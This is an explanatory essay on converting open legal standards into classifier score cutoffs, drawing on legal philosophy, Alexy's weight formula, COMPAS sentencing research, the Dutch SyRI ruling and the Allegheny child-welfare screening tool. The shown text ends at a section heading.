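# Turning Legal Standards into Score Cutoffs: Methods, Evidence and What Is Lost

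## What a legal standard is and how a score cutoff works

A legal standard is a norm whose content is decided only when someone applies it to a case. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Whether driving at 50 miles per hour violates it depends on the road, the weather and the traffic, and a police officer or judge decides afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers set its content in advance. An officer with a radar gun can apply it without judging how careful the driver was.

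Many of the norms that govern what officials may do to people are standards. Reasonable suspicion is the US standard for a brief police stop. The officer must be able to state specific facts that support more than a hunch, but they need not amount to the probable cause required for an arrest. Proportionality requires that a measure or punishment not be excessive in relation to its aim or to the wrong done. Constitutional courts use it to judge restrictions on rights, and sentencing judges use it to fit the sentence to the crime. Imminent risk means that serious harm is likely to happen soon enough that action cannot wait. In many places, a child welfare worker who finds imminent risk may remove a child from home before going to court.

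Police forces, welfare agencies and courts have traditionally applied such standards by judgment, one case at a time. They increasingly use a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, usually by computing a number, called a score, for each. The agency picks a cutoff, the score at which it treats a case differently, for example by sending an investigator or keeping a defendant in jail until trial. Whether the agency is still applying the same norm or has replaced it depends a good deal on why the standard was open to begin with.

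### Open texture, vagueness and ambiguity

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most words for things in the world have "open texture". Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say a word has open texture if there could be an object such that neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the object settle whether the word applies. Waismann's example was a creature that looks, feels and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. Nobody who used the word "cat" had decided whether such a creature would be an extraordinary cat or a new species, because nobody had needed to.

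Shapiro and Roberts borrow the example of the word "mother" from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once medicine could separate the two roles, asking which woman was the real mother was unproductive, and people had to coin new terms.

Ambiguity is a different problem, in which an expression has two or more distinct meanings and it is unclear which one the speaker had in mind. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) recounts the English case of Raffles v. Wichelhaus (1864), about a contract for cotton to arrive on a ship called Peerless. Two ships had that name, and each party said he had meant a different one. A sailing date in the contract would have prevented the dispute.

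A vague term, such as "heap" or "pink", has no sharp boundary. Vagueness too can be remedied, at least for practical purposes. Shapiro and Roberts suggest agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. Waismann wrote, "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." With open texture, nobody knows in advance where the gap will appear or what rule would fill it.

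Philosophers dispute how sharply vagueness and open texture can be distinguished. The article *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues that Waismann was wrong to treat open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and that his account of vagueness was poor. Shapiro and Roberts decline to say whether one is a kind of the other. The practical difference is probably enough for law. A numerical speed limit removes the vagueness of "reasonable speed" but not its open texture, because no number provides for circumstances the drafters never imagined.

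In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law with an imaginary ban on vehicles in a park. A motor car is clearly a vehicle. Bicycles, airplanes and roller skates share only some of a car's features, so whoever applies the ban has to choose whether it covers them. Hart thought that more careful drafting could not avoid this, because people who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their own aims are partly unformed. A council that bans vehicles has decided that quiet matters more than cars, but not whether it matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because nobody raised that question. When a toy car turns up, someone must weigh the two, and doing so makes the aim of the ban more definite. In Hart's view, a drafter settles such questions "in advance, but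 also in the dark" by fixing the meaning of "vehicle" to avoid having to choose later.

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, thought Hart had conceded too little. His *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) answered an earlier version of Hart's argument by imagining local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the ban covers it. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller used the example to insist that the words of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by themselves.

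Rules, like standards, leave some decisions to whoever applies them. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, cites a 2013 experiment in which 52 programmers each independently wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. Run on the same real driving data, their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of citations. The text of a speed limit does not specify whether driving at 57 mph in a 55 mph zone for ten minutes is one violation, several, or nothing worth a ticket, so whoever writes the code has to decide. The difference between a rule and a standard is therefore one of degree, though a large one.

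### What openness buys and what it costs

Every norm has some open texture, but Hart explains that lawmakers add more by writing "reasonable" when circumstances would often change our judgement of an act. Killing is wrong in nearly every setting, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe, so a rule works. It is harder to write rules for taking care not to injure people. Stopping, looking and listening at a crossing takes almost no sacrifice, unless a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. Nobody can rank all the possible combinations of danger and sacrifice beforehand, so the law of negligence asks for reasonable care and lets courts decide afterwards what that meant in each case. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on machine-checkable legal reasoning, counts proportionality assessments and reasonableness standards among the open-textured parts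 of law for similar reasons, though it argues that software could at least check whether a decision had addressed every required factor.

The economic version of the argument is about when to pay. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, pointed out that a rule usually costs more to create, since lawmakers must research and decide its content before any case arises. A standard is cheap to write, and the bill arrives later, for the people who must work out what it requires of them and for the courts that must apply it. Let a rule cost *F*<sub>r</sub> to create and *c*<sub>r</sub> each time someone applies it, and a standard *F*<sub>s</sub> and *c*<sub>s</sub>. Over *n* cases the rule is cheaper when

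*n* (*c*<sub>s</sub> − *c*<sub>r</sub>) > *F*<sub>r</sub> − *F*<sub>s</sub>.

Suppose a rule costs $100,000 to create and $50 per case to apply, while a standard costs $10,000 to create and $500 per case. The total costs are equal at 200 cases, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. Speeding is so common that a rule pays for itself within days. For a type of accident that happens twice in a decade, researching the ideal rule would waste money. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule, because they can find out what it requires more easily than they can predict what a court will later decide under a standard.

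Standards also stay useful longer than rules. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025), which proposes a copyright doctrine for AI training, notes that courts often rely on standards for new technology because its effects are uncertain, and that rules can quickly become obsolete.

Open norms make the law less predictable. Someone who must take reasonable care may learn what that required only when a court rules that they failed to take it. Experiments with judges suggest that officials also apply open norms unevenly, and such norms give power to whoever applies them. In *The Death of Law?*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) use drunk driving to compare an open norm with a fixed limit. If the offence were driving when impairment makes it "unduly dangerous", the wording would match the law's purpose perfectly, but each driver would depend on the opinion of the officer who made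 the stop. A fixed blood-alcohol limit gives the officer something definite to test, but it lets some badly impaired drivers go free and convicts others who were driving well enough. Endicott and Yeung call both failings arbitrariness, because in both the outcome does not follow from the reasons for having the law. They think that for drunk driving the vague offence would be more arbitrary than the fixed limit.

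The law already uses a simple score cutoff in the blood-alcohol limit for drivers. A breathalyser estimates a driver's blood alcohol, which correlates with danger, and driving above a set level is an offence. A classifier's score can be used in the same way, but it combines many measurements instead of relying on one.

### From a case to a score

Suppose that a state lets its licensing agency suspend any driver who poses "an unreasonable danger to others". Police and doctors have referred 1,000 drivers, and the agency wants a classifier to help it choose among them. (The example and its figures are invented.)

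The developers begin with records of past drivers. For each driver they collect features, the facts that the model takes as input: age, miles driven, earlier tickets, and perhaps hard braking logged by an insurer's device. They also need a label, the recorded outcome or human verdict that they train the model to predict. Databases don't record "unreasonable danger", so the developers choose an event that is recorded, such as an injury crash in police records within 24 months. The 24 months are the time window, so a crash in month 25 does not count. The label is a proxy, a stand-in for the danger that the statute is about. It is imperfect because many dangerous drivers go two years without hitting anyone, and some careful drivers are in crashes that other people cause.

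The developers could have chosen a different label, such as the verdicts of experienced examiners or how far each person's driving departs from what most drivers do, and the classifier would have been different. The second of these labels would confuse the reasonable person with the average person, a mistake lawyers know well. As Rane points out, the two differ because the average person sometimes texts while driving.

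Training then adjusts the weight on each feature until the model's scores fit the past labels as closely as possible. The trained model computes a score for a new driver from that driver's features. Some tools report a probability, while others report a rank. A rank is easy to misread because a driver who ranks as riskier than 95% of past drivers may still have only a small chance of crashing.

A score that is a probability should be well calibrated, meaning that about 20% of drivers who score 20% go on to crash. Calibration describes groups, and it does not show that the model can tell drivers apart. If 10% of all drivers crash, a model that gave every driver a score of 10% would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A useful model also gives different drivers different scores, as the agency's does. The table shows what would happen to the 1,000 drivers if the agency left them all on the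 road.

| Score | Drivers | Crash within 24 months | No crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

Calibration is perfect in every row (30 of 150 is 20%, and 30 of 50 is 60%). The base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%.

The agency sets its cutoff at 20% and suspends the 200 drivers at or above it. Of these, 60 would have crashed (true positives) and 140 would not have (false positives). Of the 800 drivers below the cutoff, 40 crash (false negatives) and 760 do not (true negatives).

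So the agency catches 60 of the 100 drivers who would have crashed, and 70% of the people it suspends would not have crashed. These figures don't mean the model is broken, because when an outcome is uncommon, even a fairly good model flags many people to whom it never happens. Overall accuracy is not much help in judging the result. The agency classifies 820 of the 1,000 drivers correctly, but it would have classified 900 correctly if it had suspended nobody.

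Raising the cutoff to 60% reduces false positives from 140 to 20 but increases false negatives from 40 to 70. Moving the cutoff can never reduce both at once, because the scores stay the same. A formula can determine where to set the cutoff, but it requires a value for how bad a needless suspension is compared with a crash that the agency failed to prevent, and the crash records do not contain that value.

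### What the cutoff does to the standard

Before the agency used the classifier, an examiner who suspended a driver had to decide whether that person, given their history, was an unreasonable danger. If the agency follows the cutoff strictly, a driver counts as an unreasonable danger when the model estimates a 20% or higher chance of a recorded injury crash within 24 months, and nobody decides whether that particular driver is dangerous.

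The standard has become a rule defined by the label, the data and the cutoff, all of which the agency chose before it opened any driver's file. Changing the label from injury crashes to all crashes makes drivers who scrape bumpers in tight city parking look more dangerous. Training on data from counties where police record every collision produces higher scores than training on data from counties where they do not. Raising the cutoff from 20% to 60% lets 150 more people keep their licences, although their driving has not changed.

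A classifier can weigh hundreds of features, much as an examiner weighs all the circumstances, and still work as a rule, like a speed limit. Kaplow distinguished how detailed a norm is from when it gets its content. A tax code, for example, is very detailed but consists largely of rules. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, argued that software in general acts according to rules rather than standards. Mayson (2022), in *But What Is Personalized Law?*, takes a compatible view of norms that use data to fit each person. Mayson argues that all rules generalise in some way, and that these ones specify more in advance about what people must do.

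Mayson also points out that score cutoffs are unusual rules, because many of them prescribe a social outcome, such as a level of risk, while an ordinary rule prescribes conduct. A driver can obey a speed limit of 55, but it is much less clear how someone could obey "keep your score below 20%", particularly if age is among the features. The blood-alcohol limit has a mild form of this problem, since, as Endicott and Yeung remark, it is a better guide for the police officer than for the driver. The problem is worse with a classifier, because officials know from the cutoff exactly what to do, but the person being scored may learn almost nothing from it about how to act.

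A cutoff removes the vagueness of "unreasonable danger", just as 1.835 metres removes the vagueness of "tall", but it does not resolve open texture, the uncertainty about how a rule applies to cases nobody foresaw. Suppose one of the drivers at 60% had cataract surgery last month, and no feature records eyesight. An examiner who hears of the surgery has to consider whether the old crashes still matter, while the model still computes 60%. In Hart's toy car example, somebody at least notices that the rule has a gap, whereas a classifier returns a score for every case, however strange, so the gap may go unnoticed. An agency can preserve some of the standard by letting its staff override the score. How much it preserves depends on what the staff know and how often they use the power.

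### Does cheap prediction end the choice?

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, argue that prediction and communication are becoming so easy that lawmakers will no longer have to choose between rules and standards. A legislature would enact a goal, and machines would translate it into simple commands, called micro-directives, one for every possible situation. The machines would then send each citizen the command that applies at the moment of choice. For "drive at a reasonable speed", the dashboard might show 43 for a particular bend in the rain. The driver would get an instruction that is as clear as a rule and fits the circumstances as a standard would.

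In Kaplow's terms, the cost of working out a norm's content in advance falls so far that waiting no longer saves anything. This is a good argument if cost was the only reason to wait. But even on cost, Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. It argues that better legal search and prediction favour standards by making it easier to foresee how a court will apply them, which reduces the uncertainty that was their main flaw.

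Hart's second handicap, unsettled aims, is the harder problem for Casey and Niblett, because more data reduces ignorance of fact but doesn't settle what a legislature wants. A machine instructed only to minimise accidents would set every speed limit at zero, so before it runs, someone has to state how much risk is acceptable for each minute of travel saved. Legislatures often write "reasonable" because they have not agreed on that trade-off.

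Endicott and Yeung make the fullest reply, which applies even if the machines work well. They argue that law orders social life through general rules. A society run by particular commands that a prediction system derives from patterns in data would have replaced law with management, and the state would have decided only that people must obey the machine. This would weaken what they call private agency, which requires the state to treat people as capable of deciding and acting for themselves. It would also weaken public agency, the community's capacity to act through officials who give reasons and answer for them.

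Endicott and Yeung test the point on a proposal by other scholars that, when someone dies without a will, software should infer from the person's online data who ought to get the property. They observe that if the purpose of inheritance law were to satisfy preferences, a good enough model could overrule a written will as well, since wills go out of date and people write them under pressure. Most people would object to that because the law gives people the power to decide, which is different from giving them what a model predicts they would like.

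They acknowledge that their objection has limits. In their view, an alcohol limit that adjusts to how each driver is driving need not harm either kind of agency. Nor need a machine that grades driving tests, and the machine might well grade better than a human examiner. But they would not let the state replace the voting age with a computed estimate of each citizen's competence to vote, however accurate, because the right to vote comes from membership of the community and nobody should have to earn it with a good profile.

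Reasonable suspicion, proportionality and imminent risk fall somewhere between the driving test and the vote. Each involves some prediction that events could prove right or wrong, and each also requires an official to answer for their decision about a particular person.

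## Deciding which part of a standard can be predicted: proportionality

The first step in turning a standard into a cutoff is to separate what an official must forecast from what the official must judge. In the licensing example, the official forecasts how likely a driver is to crash and judges whether that likelihood is "unreasonable."

Legal standards differ in how much forecasting they involve. Deciding whether a risk is imminent is largely a forecast. Judging proportionality usually requires much less forecasting, since nobody has to predict anything to decide that ten years in prison is too much for stealing a bicycle. Some questions of proportionality do depend on predictions, and it helps to identify which ones.

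### What a score could supply at each stage

Constitutional courts usually divide proportionality into stages. *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (2022), which classifies arguments in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, briefly defines most of them. The state must have a legitimate purpose for limiting a right. The means must be suitable for that purpose. They must also be necessary, meaning that no other suitable means would limit the right less. In the last stage, called balancing or proportionality in the narrow sense, the court decides whether the gain justifies the loss. The European Court does not strictly separate necessity from balancing.

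Suppose a city bars everyone under 16 from its centre after 10 p.m. to reduce assaults. The first stage of the proportionality test involves no prediction, because whether a city may restrict people's movements to prevent violence is a question of law.

To judge suitability, the court needs a forecast of how many fights the curfew would prevent. An ordinary risk score instead estimates how likely a teenager is to get into a fight if things go on as they are, and it can do this very accurately without helping to estimate the curfew's effect. To estimate that effect, researchers would have to compare the city with similar places that have no curfew.

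The necessity test requires the same kind of estimate for every alternative. If the curfew would prevent ten assaults a month and late-night buses would prevent nine, the court still has to decide whether preventing one more assault is reason enough to reject the buses. The estimate of ten assaults is useful again at the balancing stage, but it covers only what the city gains. Better data would not show how much it matters that thousands of teenagers who have never hit anyone must stay at home.

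Software can also help without forecasting anything. *Closing the Loop* gives the example of a company that faces both EU and US sanctions and wants to argue that they are disproportionate. A formal checker could confirm that the precedents in its argument exist and that the argument skips no stage of the test. Lawyers would still have to judge whether the argument is persuasive.

### Alexy's weight formula

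The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy made the best-known attempt to put balancing into numbers. He begins with what he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, turns this into a formula for the weight of the restricted right in a particular case:

*W*<sub>i,j</sub> = (*I*<sub>i</sub> × *W*<sub>i</sub> × *R*<sub>i</sub>) / (*I*<sub>j</sub> × *W*<sub>j</sub> × *R*<sub>j</sub>)

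*i* is the right that the state restricts, and *j* is the competing right or public interest. *I*<sub>i</sub> is how seriously the measure interferes with *i*, and *I*<sub>j</sub> is how seriously *j* would suffer without the measure. Each *I* is 1 for light, 2 for moderate or 4 for serious. *W*<sub>i</sub> and *W*<sub>j</sub> are the weights of *i* and *j* in the abstract (life, for example, counts for more than the general freedom to do as one likes), and they cancel out when they are equal. *R*<sub>i</sub> and *R*<sub>j</sub> are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. Each *R* is 1 if the assumptions are reliable, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false.

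If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure is justified. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which in Alexy's view leaves room for discretion.

Alexy takes his examples from the German Federal Constitutional Court. The court thought compulsory health warnings on tobacco interfered only lightly with the producers' freedom to pursue their trade, and that the health reasons were serious, which gives 1/4. In a harder case, the satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple", and a lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The constitutional court regarded the award as a serious interference with free expression. It considered the first insult, which was part of a running joke about people's names, moderate at most, so the result is at least 4/2 =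 2 and the magazine wins on that insult. It considered the second a serious violation of the officer's rights, which gives 4/4 = 1, and it let damages for that insult stand.

Neither case turned on a forecast, but the court's ruling on the criminal ban on cannabis did. The judges accepted that the legislature was uncertain whether the ban was needed to protect public health, and called its assumptions "maintainable", so *R*<sub>j</sub> is ½. The effect of the ban on liberty was certain, so *R*<sub>i</sub> is 1. If the danger to health was serious and the abstract weights were equal, the formula becomes

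*W*<sub>i,j</sub> = (*I*<sub>i</sub> × 1) / (4 × ½) = *I*<sub>i</sub> / 2.

The court upheld the ban, so the result cannot have been more than 1, and *I*<sub>i</sub> cannot have been more than 2. Alexy concludes that the court must have regarded the ban as a moderate interference at most.

A predictive model could contribute here. Good evidence that the ban protected health would raise *R*<sub>j</sub> to 1, so even a serious interference would pass, at 4/4. If the legislature's assumption were merely "not evidently false", only a light interference would pass. Forecasts can therefore change the outcome through the reliability terms, but *I* and *W* depend on what the constitution values.

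Alexy also worked backwards in the cannabis case, taking the verdict as given and inferring how serious the judges thought the ban was. The formula is a good way to find out what a court must have believed, but the judges could not have used it to decide how serious the ban was. The result also depends on how the scale is numbered. If "serious" were 3 instead of 4 and everything else stayed the same, a moderate interference would give 2/(3 × ½), or about 1.33, and the ban would fail. Alexy doubles the numbers at each step because he thinks intrusions on a right become increasingly hard to justify as they grow. That view of rights may well be correct, but the arithmetic cannot establish it.

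The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that there are no rational standards for weighing rights, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. The legal scholar Bernhard Schlink called the results subjective. Alexy replies that judges give reasons for calling an interference light or serious, and that others can examine those reasons. He concedes that the real premises of his formula are "not numbers but judgments". *Una vez más*, a Spanish-language article on the formula, objects to the arithmetic itself. It argues that the laws of balancing only limit a decision-maker's discretion, whereas the formula treats them as determining which side should be preferred.

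Alexy's reply to Habermas is a problem for anyone who hopes to automate the inputs. An agency could train a classifier on past rulings to predict whether judges would call an interference serious. The predictions might be accurate, but they would not include the reasons on which Alexy's defence depends. Advisers at the Dutch Council of State made much the same point in an opinion that the Hague District Court (2020) later quoted. They said that some algorithms predict the outcomes of court cases fairly well, but not from the merits, so these algorithms provide no legal justification for their predictions.

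Alexy also thinks that the scale has to be coarse. Nine steps are still intelligible, but he doubts that anyone could understand a finer classification such as "seriously slightly moderate", and judges cannot justify a classification that they do not understand. He rules out a continuous scale from 0 to 1. If a model rated one intrusion 0.73 and another 0.71, no judge could defend the difference.

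### Blame and risk in sentencing

On the retributive view, a proportionate sentence fits the crime already committed and how much the offender is to blame for it. In risk-based sentencing, a judge imprisons someone for longer because they are likely to offend again and cannot harm the public from a cell. A classifier can help predict reoffending, but no later event can show whether a five-year sentence was deserved.

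Most sentencing systems pursue both aims. Limiting retributivism, a theory associated with the legal scholar Norval Morris, is one way to combine them. On this view, desert is too imprecise to fix an exact sentence, but it can rule out sentences that are clearly too harsh or too lenient. If a burglary deserves between two and four years, the judge may consider risk in choosing a sentence within that range, but may not go above four years however dangerous the burglar seems.

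The two aims conflict over youth. In Roper v. Simmons (2005) the US Supreme Court barred the death penalty for juvenile offenders, and in Miller v. Alabama (2012) it barred mandatory life sentences without parole for them. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in Miller that juveniles have "diminished culpability and greater prospects for reform". But young people are more impulsive and more easily led by their friends, which makes them less to blame for a crime and more likely to commit another.

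Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, measured how strongly age affects COMPAS, a commercial risk tool whose formula is secret. They took the violence scores of 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and calculated how much of the variation in scores each known fact about the defendants explained. Age alone explained 57%, while current charges, juvenile record, earlier arrests and earlier imprisonment together explained only about 20%. Age explained 27% of the variation in COMPAS's general reoffending score.

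Stevenson and Slobogin also report that 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds on average. That comparison is less informative than it sounds, because they had added five points to every score to remove negative numbers, and a different constant would have changed the ratio. The added points do not affect the 57% figure. Age may influence scores partly through facts missing from the data, such as employment, but as they say, this makes little practical difference to a young defendant with a high score. The scores came from pretrial custody decisions, so the study shows what goes into a score but not how judges use it at sentencing.

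Other tools also give age a lot of weight. In the federal tool for people already convicted, being 18 adds two points, the same as having three to six earlier arrests. In Virginia's sentencing worksheets, age can add more points than a list of felony convictions. There has been little research on the implications. *Young and Dangerous*, a later law review article, found only one earlier article, by Stevenson and Slobogin, that directly addressed the use of youth in risk tools.

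Stevenson and Slobogin imagine two defendants. James is 18 and charged with marijuana possession. He has a similar charge pending and once failed to appear in court. Carl is 40, charged with aggravated assault, and has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. The two could easily receive the same COMPAS violence score, and the score may be accurate for both, because violent crime falls so steeply with age that they may be equally likely to commit it. But Carl's score comes mostly from things he chose to do, while James's comes mostly from his age.

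A judge who sees only "high risk of violence" may take it as a statement about James's character. His age would then count against him twice, as a sign of danger and as a sign of bad character, even though it should reduce his blame. The same fact can reduce a person's blame and increase their risk, but it makes no sense to treat it as increasing their blame as well. Stevenson and Slobogin compare this mistake to Huckaby v. Florida (1977). The trial court in that case accepted that a murderer's mental illness reduced his guilt but still sentenced him to death, partly because the killing was so gruesome. The Florida Supreme Court reversed the sentence because the gruesomeness was a result of the illness.

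They propose telling the judge which factors contributed most to each score. For James these would be his age, the pending charge and the missed court date. This should make it harder to mistake risk for blame, and it would take little effort. The judge would still not know how much reduced blame it takes to offset a given increase in danger. A developer could combine both in a single sentencing score, but would first have to set that trade-off, which is a matter of sentencing policy.

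There is still a reasonable case for using a risk score within a range set by desert. Judges who care about public safety will guess at risk anyway, and a score's error rate is easier to check than a hunch's. Scores can also support leniency, for example by identifying people a judge could safely send to a community programme instead of prison. The range protects everyone from a sentence longer than they deserve. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar position, allowing judges to consider a COMPAS score but warning them against making it the deciding factor.

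The range does not remove the conflict over youth. Suppose a burglary deserves two to four years for an adult, and a judge lowers the range to between 18 months and three years for a 19-year-old. The 19-year-old has a high risk score and gets three years, while a 45-year-old who committed the same burglary has a low score and gets two. Neither sentence is more than the offender deserves, yet the one who is less to blame serves longer. Limiting retributivism permits this, but stricter retributivists would say that doing so gives up proportionality between offenders. The wider the range, the stronger their objection. If the law allows anything from one year to twenty, desert hardly limits the sentence. The case for scores is therefore strongest where ranges are narrow and the judge sets the range before seeing the score.

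### Whether the system itself is proportionate

Judges also apply proportionality to prediction systems themselves. The system may calculate something other than proportionality, such as the likelihood of fraud. The court has to decide whether using the system restricts people's rights too much, which is possible even if its predictions are perfectly accurate.

The Hague District Court decided a case of this kind in February 2020. It concerned SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. SyRI linked records from many public bodies, covering 17 categories of data, including work, housing and taxes. A risk model gave people points for each indicator of possible fraud, with more points for rarer indicators. Analysts checked the result only if the score was above a cutoff that officials had fixed beforehand. They could then issue a risk report,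 which marked the person as worth investigating. Agencies could keep the report for up to two years.

Several civil rights groups sued, relying on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. At the early stages of the test, nobody disputed that the government had a legitimate purpose, and the Hague District Court accepted that there was a pressing social need, noting uncontested estimates of between half a billion and one billion euros in welfare fraud. The claimants said that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the court held that the government did not have to prove beforehand that the system worked.

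The court ruled against the government on the balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The government had kept the indicators and the risk model secret, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not check how the model worked or whether anyone had properly validated it. The government also did not automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so they could hardly defend themselves. Officials had used the system only in what they called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that it would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. The court could not tell whether SyRI discriminated. Because the law contained too few safeguards to make up for the secrecy, the court declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect.

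The court did not decide whether SyRI would have been lawful if its model had been published. It also criticised the amount of data involved and the lack of independent review before each project, so publishing the model alone might not have been enough.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach to a larger system in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). An EU directive requires member states to process air passengers' booking records systematically to find people who might be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the directive. The court upheld it, a decision the digital rights network EDRi regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022). But the court read the directive as allowing only what is strictly necessary, which narrowed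 its scope considerably.

States may use the records only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel, though an indirect link is enough, according to EU Reporter. They may extend the scheme to flights within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, and a court or independent body must be able to review that decision. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, states may compare the records only with databases of people or objects that are wanted or under alert, and the judgment contains language meant to limit the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the search criteria.

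Under this ruling, the same software can be lawful on flights between two EU countries during a terrorist threat and unlawful once the threat has passed. An agency therefore cannot permanently establish that a system is proportionate by testing its accuracy before launch, so someone has to keep checking whether the circumstances still justify its use.

### When proportionality became a number

A balance can be struck in advance for a whole class of cases instead of case by case. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) calls this definitional balancing and says that it gives lower courts and legislatures guidance about future cases. A cutoff can record such a balance if somebody weighed both sides before choosing it.

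Militaries have set cutoffs for predicted civilian deaths. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Commanders must therefore work out what harm is foreseeable and weigh it against the advantage (Chatham House, 2018). A non-combatant casualty cutoff value replaces much of that weighing with a fixed number. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) explains that a strike may go ahead without higher approval if the forecast number of civilian deaths is below the cutoff, and objects that the law requires commanders to assess each case. According to Defense Daily, the US limits followed an incident in October 2001, when a military lawyer stopped a strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because four unidentified people were near him. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of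 the Obama administration. Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander, recalled that whenever he asked to exceed it, the head of US Central Command told him to use his own judgment. The Pentagon dropped the values in 2018, saying they were not "effective or useful". Chris Woods of the monitoring group Airwars disagreed, arguing that civilian harm fell when the number was low. But Marc Garlasco, a former targeting officer, said that the military never compared its forecasts with the actual deaths, so even the part that a model could predict was unreliable. A broader programme to protect civilians began in 2022, but *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. It may now return in part, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

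### A test for reviewers

Reviewers can check a proposed system for these problems by listing each element of the legal standard with the input that measures it. The table shows this check for a judge who must choose a proportionate sentence and has a COMPAS violence score.

| Element of the standard | Input that answers it |
|---|---|
| How serious was the crime? | The facts of the case, which the judge must assess |
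| How much is the offender to blame? | None in the tool; youth raises the score although it lowers blame |
| How likely is the offender to be violent again? | The score |
| Would a longer sentence reduce that danger? | None; the score does not estimate the effect of prison |
| Is the whole sentence excessive? | None; the judge must decide |

The score covers only one of the five questions. That is acceptable if the judge actually answers the other four, so the reviewer should find out who is responsible for each and what information that person has. If a cutoff triggers the sentence automatically, nobody answers them, and the system presents a prediction of violence as a judgment of proportionality. The reviewer should also look for features, such as age, that bear on two elements in opposite directions, because a single score will hide the conflict. An outside reviewer of SyRI could not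 have completed the second column because the government would not disclose the indicators.

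## Choosing the outcome and the time window: imminent risk to children

Imminent risk should be easier to turn into a score than proportionality, because most of it is a forecast. But developers can train a classifier only on recorded outcomes, and no agency keeps a list of children who were in imminent danger. They do keep records of phone calls, investigations, court orders and foster placements. Developers have to pick one of these as the label, and the classifier then predicts that event, whatever the agency calls the score.

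The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is a well-documented example. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used it since August 2016 to help decide which calls about children to investigate.

### How the Allegheny tool works

Pennsylvania law requires Allegheny County to investigate every report of child abuse, including physical and sexual abuse, but lets the county's call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of a more general risk, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) estimates that these discretionary reports make up about 82% of all reports. The tool affects only these reports, so the decision to investigate many of the most urgent calls doesn't depend on a score.

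*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains how the second version of the tool, which replaced the first in late 2018, was built. The researchers started with 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child in one report, and kept the 45,801 in which the county had investigated. The label was whether a court placed the child outside the home within two years, which happened in about 18% of the training data. The features came from public records and included earlier reports about the family, time in the county jail, juvenile probation, use of mental health services and details from birth certificates.

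The model computes a probability for each child, and the county converts it to a rank from 1 to 20. Each number covers 5% of the past records, so a child who scores 20 has a higher predicted probability than 95% of them. Among the children who scored 20 when the developers tested the model, courts placed about 55% within two years.

Screeners see the highest score in the household, or a label that replaces it, rather than a score for each child. Under the current rules (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), if the highest score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" and the county investigates unless a supervisor objects. If no score is above 12 and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. In all other cases the screener sees the number and decides. The workers who carry out an investigation never see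 the score. Supervisors often override the defaults, and *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found that caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to match a score.

### One score for a whole household

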